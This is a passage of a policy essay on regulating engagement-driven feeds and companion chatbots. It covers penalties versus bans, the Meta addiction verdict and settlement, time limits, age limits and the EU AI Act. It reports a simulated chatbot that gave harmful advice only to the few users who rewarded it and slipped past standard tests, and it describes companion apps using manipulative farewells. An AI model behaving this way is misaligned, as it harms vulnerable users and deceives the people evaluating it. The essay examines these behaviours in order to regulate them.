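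Regulators could multiply the penalty to make up for harm they can't detect, but they would need to know how much they were missing, and with preference change they usually don't. The undetected share may also grow as companies train against the measurement. In the simulated therapy conversations, the chatbot gave harmful advice only to the 2% of users who rewarded it, and standard tests missed this. A penalty based on average harm would have been very small for that chatbot. A rule against training on users' ratings would have prevented the behaviour, and an inspector could check compliance from the company's training records without measuring anyone's preferences.

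A strict limit is therefore likely to do better than a graded penalty when the forbidden design is worth little to users, or when harm is hard to measure, falls on a few people, or rises suddenly at some threshold. If a slightly more compelling feed can turn a habit that would fade into one that sustains itself, a penalty set slightly too low could allow a lot of lasting damage. A graded penalty does better when harm rises gradually, regulators can measure it reasonably well, and the same kind of influence is valuable in some products and worthless in others. Mistakes in setting the penalty also matter less if the changes are reversible, because regulators can adjust it as they learn.

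A government could ban a short list of designs that have little value and could plausibly cause lasting harm, and apply penalties to other kinds of influence. If a ban is meant to preserve option value, the rule should also include a way to gather evidence, such as trials with volunteers, and an end date that applies unless the evidence supports renewing the ban.

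## Limits that have been adopted or proposed, from training objectives to age bans

Governments have concentrated on protecting children, mainly by limiting their time on apps, the features they see and their access to accounts. They have done less about what companies train feeds and chatbots to maximize, although those objectives create the incentive to change users. Only some of these limits need to be justified by arguing that such changes are hard to reverse.

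| Measure | What it acts on | Who has to comply | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits and break reminders | Temptation at the moment of choice | Users who set a limit, or companies that must provide one | Loss of control |
| Bans on features | Temptation and missing stopping points | Companies | Loss of control or ordinary harm |
| Rules on training objectives | The incentive to change users | Developers | Ordinary harm, or irreversibility where users are content |
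| Age limits | All exposure, including pressure from friends | Companies | Ordinary harm, or irreversibility where the harm is uncertain |
| Bans on manipulation | Influence that impairs a person's judgement | Anyone who supplies or uses the system | Ordinary harm |

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. TikTok and Snap, which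 owns Snapchat, settled before the trial.

Section 230, a US law, shields companies from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The jury didn't have to decide whether the apps had changed what she wanted or whether she would recover. An app can be a substantial cause of someone's problems without being the only one, so the verdict doesn't depend on rejecting Meta's response that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The verdict is also compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments, since an app can badly harm one user while barely affecting most others.

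The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and by mid-July both companies were challenging the outcome (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). The later test cases have mostly ended in settlements. *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the next two teenagers in line for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with all the companies. Jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial began in late October. The plaintiffs were two more teenagers, who said they had used YouTube from as early as age 3. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with both by the end of that week, and Snap followed on 2 November (Reuters, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*).

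The largest settlement came from a separate case brought by state attorneys general, who accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, without admitting wrongdoing, Meta agreed to change both apps for teenagers and to pay up to $17.1 billion in total to nearly every US state. A federal judge soon approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

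The settlement payment alone gives Meta little reason to change. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?*, puts the cost at about three months' profit. Meta will pay it over ten years, at roughly 2.5% of its current annual profit per year. The amount doesn't depend on how compulsively teenagers use the apps from now on, so the pressure to change has to come from the required design changes and the threat of further lawsuits.

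Liability resembles the graded penalty, because a company can keep a harmful feature if it is willing to pay for the damage. Allcott and colleagues suggest in their policy brief that liability could make companies take account of the harm their designs do to users. But people have to notice a harm before they can sue over it. If a feed has left someone content with tastes she would once have disliked, she has no complaint to bring, so lawsuits are a poor remedy for the kind of change described in the argument from irreversibility.

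### Time limits and break reminders

The least restrictive limits are those people set for themselves. In the 2020 phone experiment, a tool for setting such limits cut use of six popular apps by 22 minutes a day. Most participants set limits after researchers guided them through the process. Most phones already have a similar tool, but few people use it, partly because it is hard to find in the settings menu. Allcott and colleagues propose requiring platforms and phone makers to build in better tools and prompt people to use them. They also suggest default limits that people could adjust or turn off.

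A time limit that can't be lifted may stop a user from answering an urgent message, and she may then abandon the tool. A limit she can lift with one tap barely restrains her, and the tools built into Apple and Google phones mostly let people override a limit at once. Allcott and colleagues think a short delay could solve both problems. A user who reaches her 30-minute limit might, for example, have to wait two minutes for more time. She would then be deciding about the near future instead of the next second, so if temptation fades quickly, her decision would be closer to what she would have chosen that morning. The best length for the delay is not yet known.

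Self-set limits don't help people who don't want them. About 42% of the participants in the 2020 experiment didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and some of them may have had a problem they didn't recognize. Teenagers may want limits even less, since many haven't yet formed a view of how much social media is good for them. The Meta settlement therefore sets limits for them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either one. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that the two hours cover Instagram and Facebook combined, and that the apps must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at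 60 and 90 minutes.

A cap on hours is a crude way to target compulsive use. Suppose one teenager plans to spend 20 minutes a day on Instagram but usually spends 100, while another plans to spend three hours a day there on a photography project and does. A two-hour daily cap doesn't affect the first and cuts the second's use by an hour. This mismatch is a concern because Xiao and colleagues found that addictive use, but not total screen time, predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour in American children.

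The interruptions are better aimed, because they give people a chance to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, suppose each video has a 95% chance of pulling a person on to the next one without any thought. Once she has had enough, she watches 19 more videos on average. If an interruption five videos later always makes her stop and think, the average falls to

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵ ≈ 4.3

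Real interruptions will have less effect than this, because people learn to dismiss them. The first interruption also comes too late for a teenager who wanted to watch for only five minutes.

Teenagers can also move to other apps. In the 2020 election study, adults who left Instagram spent essentially all the time they saved on other apps. To address this, the settlement makes about $5 billion of the payment depend on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If they do, Meta's night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and its daily limit will fall to an hour. According to the Illinois announcement, that hour would apply to each platform separately, so a teenager who uses four apps could still spend four hours a day on them.

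Lawmakers have also required reminders in companion chatbots. A California law passed in 2025 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. New York's law requires a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human. China's draft rules of December 2025 called for prompting users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

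These intervals are too long to help most people. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, puts average daily use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes. Someone who spent 93 minutes on it in one sitting would not see a reminder under any of the three rules. People with companions usually know they are talking to software, so the suggestion to take a break is probably the more useful part of the reminder.

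The case for time limits and reminders depends only on people using these systems more than they would choose to. It would hold even if every habit disappeared within a week.

### Bans on particular features

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the act. The Commission reasoned that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" people with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*). It told TikTok to consider changing the design or face a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which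 would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them.

In November the European Commission reached a second preliminary finding, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which the recommender repeatedly shows someone the same kind of harmful content. The Commission is especially worried about young people and vulnerable adults. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) cites Amnesty International research in which children who engaged with mental health videos could end up with a feed full of depressive and suicidal content. She argues for binding, industry-wide design rules.

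The February finding is about compulsive use, while the November finding is closer to preference change, because a feed could turn a passing interest into a lasting one. The Amnesty research shows how the feed responds to a child's behaviour, but not how much the child's tastes change or whether they change back. The Commission can act without knowing this, since the law covers harm to well-being whether or not it lasts.

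The Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act and consulted the public on it in 2025. The act would bring addictive design under consumer law, so it could apply to services too small for the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act.

American law has concentrated on feeds for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 bars platforms from giving under-18s an algorithmically personalized feed without a parent's consent, and California passed a similar law the same year. The Meta settlement is weaker because it only gives teenagers the option of a non-personalized feed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that this was a missed opportunity because few people change their default settings. Even on X, where switching is easy, only about a quarter of users in one sample had chosen the chronological feed. Rosenblat also thinks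 a chronological feed is a poor alternative, and would rather let users pick the topics and people the algorithm favours.

The field experiments support both the bans and her doubts about what should replace the algorithm. People spent less time on feeds without personalization, but Facebook's chronological feed showed them more content from untrustworthy sources. People may also keep following accounts they found through an algorithm, so a ban on personalized feeds might help a 12-year-old with a new account more than a 17-year-old who has followed the algorithm's suggestions for years.

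The settlement also requires Meta to block notifications at night and during school hours, turn autoplay off by default, hide like counts, and stop offering teenagers filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta doesn't have to remove infinite scroll, a gap that Jennifer King, a researcher at Stanford, mentioned to Bansal and Hendrix. The mandatory pauses will at least interrupt the scrolling.

It is hard to ban addictive features without also banning enjoyable ones, because both increase use. Allcott and colleagues propose distinguishing them by what people would choose in advance. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would rather not have it, and engaging if they would gladly allow themselves more of it in the future. A company could test autoplay by asking people every Sunday whether they want it for the coming week. If most people said no but watched for much longer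 whenever it was on, that would be good evidence that autoplay is addictive. Allcott and colleagues want more research on the distinction to guide regulators and courts.

A ban on manipulative farewells would easily pass this test. China's draft rules contained something close to one, requiring companies that offer emotional companionship to provide an easy way to exit and not to obstruct users who want to leave.

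### What a system may be trained to maximize

If a regulator bans autoplay but lets a company keep training its feed to maximize viewing time, the company will look for another way to get the same effect. Claypool argues that companion businesses gain from more users, longer sessions and more sensitive information from those users. A rule about training would act on this incentive directly.

China has gone further in this direction than the American states. The draft rules barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. The final rules, which took effect in July 2026, forbid inducing emotional dependence. But a company can produce dependence without aiming at it. If it rewards a chatbot for every user who returns the next day, the chatbot may learn to make people miss it. A rule that named forbidden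 rewards, such as return visits or session length, would be easier to enforce than one about goals.

Some AI developers have made voluntary promises about engagement. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also introduced break reminders for long sessions. But in the same statement, OpenAI said that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are also a measure of engagement, and they don't show whether people come back because the assistant is useful or because they feel unable to do without it.

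In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models. It estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which is about 1.2 million people based on the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. OpenAI also reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version.

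Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. It allows reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. This standard is sensible for compulsive use, which people often reject when they think about it. It protects less well against slow preference change, because a person's judgement on reflection may change along with her tastes.

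Outside researchers can test what a chatbot writes, as De Freitas and colleagues did by saying goodbye to companion apps, but they can't see what the company rewarded in training or how many users became dependent. OpenAI chose the definitions and tests behind its figures.

A government could get further with terms like those in the Meta settlement, under which an independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. That should be enough to discover what Meta's algorithms maximize. Meta has to produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but other recommendations are non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents and most researchers won't see the data.

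The settlement also creates a research foundation, and Meta will give it data from users who agree to share, CyberInsider reports. This is useful, but the heaviest users may be the least willing to take part. Allcott and colleagues propose that governments require platforms to share data with independent researchers, with privacy protections.

A rule on training objectives could make products worse, because people often spend longer with things that help them. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested cut their simulated recommender's engagement by about 30%. A company that can't train on session length also needs another measure of success, perhaps asking people a month later whether they are glad of the time they spent. If training encourages compulsive use, the ordinary harm is enough to justify such a rule, but if people are happy with how they have changed, the justification has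 to be the danger of locking in a change before anyone understands it.

### Age limits

Australia has adopted the broadest limit. Since 10 December 2025, major social media companies have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Neither children who evade the rule nor their parents face a penalty. In January 2026, Australia's eSafety Commissioner reported that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

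That is good evidence that the companies acted, but it doesn't show how much time children now spend on feeds. One child may have had several accounts, and a child who loses an account may borrow a parent's, lie about her age or switch to an app that the law doesn't cover. To find out whether the limit works, researchers need to measure children's total use and well-being. They also need a comparison group, which is hard to find when a law applies to every child in the country on the same day. They could compare teenagers just below the age limit with those just above it, although the two groups are often friends and affect each other.

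China's limits on video games are a reason for caution. In 2019 the government restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on holidays. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of playtime (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. After the rules, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, well below the doubling that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

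The data didn't identify which players were minors, so the study could have missed an effect on them. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rules halved heavy play among them, heavy play overall would fall by only 10%, and a small rise among adults could hide that. The result is strong evidence against the rules having transformed Chinese gaming, but weaker evidence against their having helped some children.

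An age limit can remove the pressure to join because everyone else has, which a limit on one child can't do. American college students who would have had to be paid to quit TikTok on their own were willing to pay for everyone to quit together. Parents can do this on a smaller scale. Allcott and colleagues describe *Wait Until 8th*, a pledge not to give children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade and school have signed. More than 145,000 families have signed across the United States.

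Schools can also restrict phones for everyone at once. By May 2026, at least 37 states and Washington, D.C. had laws or policies on phones in schools. Allcott and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which such restrictions improved students' well-being, academic performance or both. They consider these rules less intrusive than a ban on accounts because students can still use their phones after school.

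Children who lose access lose entertainment and contact with people of similar backgrounds who live elsewhere, according to Allcott and colleagues, who think it unclear whether no use at all is better than unregulated use. Claypool cites a survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, in which 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey is a reason to offer other help alongside a ban, but it doesn't show that the apps save lives overall, because it relies on users' own accounts and Claypool also describes deaths by suicide linked to companions.

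The argument from irreversibility fits age limits best. A child who can't have an account at 14 can have one at 16, so the restriction mostly ends by itself, while a taste or habit acquired at 14 might last. But there is little evidence that adolescents' preferences are especially hard to change back, and a lonely teenager who is kept off for two years can't get that time back. Someone who thinks feeds do ordinary harm to children can support an age limit without deciding whether the changes in preference last.

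### Free speech and age checks

American courts have to decide whether limits on feeds violate the right to free speech. Platforms argue that choosing and ordering posts is a form of expression, and users have a right to read what others write. Rules that depend on a post's content are therefore the hardest to defend. For example, a rule against drawing users deeper into harmful material requires someone to decide which material is harmful, while a rule against notifications at 2 a.m. applies regardless of content.

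According to Jackson, similar rules in state laws have had mixed results in court. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of California's law on addictive feeds in place but blocked its requirement to hide like counts. Meta has now agreed in a settlement to hide them from teenagers. Critics complain that the attorneys general used the settlement to obtain changes that judges would have struck down. Defenders reply that a company is free to agree to redesign its own product. That reply addresses Meta's objection better than its users' objections. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that it is unclear whether users whom the settlement censors could challenge it. She also fears that its limits on sexual content could lead to censorship of material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

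Any rule that protects only children requires companies to find out who is a child, which means checking adults too. Meta has a year to start distinguishing under-13s, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. Suppose a platform has 10 million teenage users and 90 million adult users, each with one account, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would identify 9.5 million teenagers and miss 500,000. It would also mistake 4.5 million adults for teenagers, so about a third of the accounts it restricted would belong to adults. Those adults would have to accept the restrictions or prove their age, perhaps with an identity document. Ruane worries that this will lead to much more data collection and surveillance of all users.

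A company can reduce the problem by asking for proof only when the software is unsure, or by having a separate service confirm a person's age without passing on her name. A government could avoid age checks by applying a rule to everyone. If infinite scroll works mostly by temptation, adults would benefit from losing it too. But a universal rule would restrict people who can consent for themselves, so it is easier to defend for features that few adults would choose in advance.

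Another objection is that users will evade the limits. Claypool cites a count of at least 337 companion apps that were earning money worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025. If a government restricts the ten largest, determined users will find others, some of which may be worse. However, a rule can be useful without perfect compliance. If half of a class leaves an app, the other half has less reason to stay. This argument is stronger for social media than for companion chatbots, which people can enjoy without friends on the app.

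### Prohibitions on manipulation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a strict limit on influence itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique substantially distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

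The conditions protect ordinary persuasion, such as an advertisement or a tutor's frank advice, but they also exclude much of what happens on feeds and companion apps. A chatbot that delays a user's departure with a teasing message probably impairs the user's decision, and the experiment on farewells shows that a regulator could prove the effect by comparing such messages with a polite goodbye. But an extra minute and a half of chatting is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have to show that such delays add up to significant harm, or that they affect people who are already in trouble.

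Slow preference change is even harder to fit under the ban. If a feed gives Ruth a taste for celebrity feuds over three years, she may never make a decision with impaired judgement, because each evening she watches what she then wants to watch. The Chinese rule on emotional dependence could cover a similar change in a chatbot's users, because it doesn't require a distorted decision, but regulators would need a way to distinguish dependence from ordinary attachment to something comforting.

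A rule against rewarding a system for changing what its users want would come closer to covering Ruth's case. It would have to be justified mainly by the argument from irreversibility, since the people it protects may not feel harmed or out of control.
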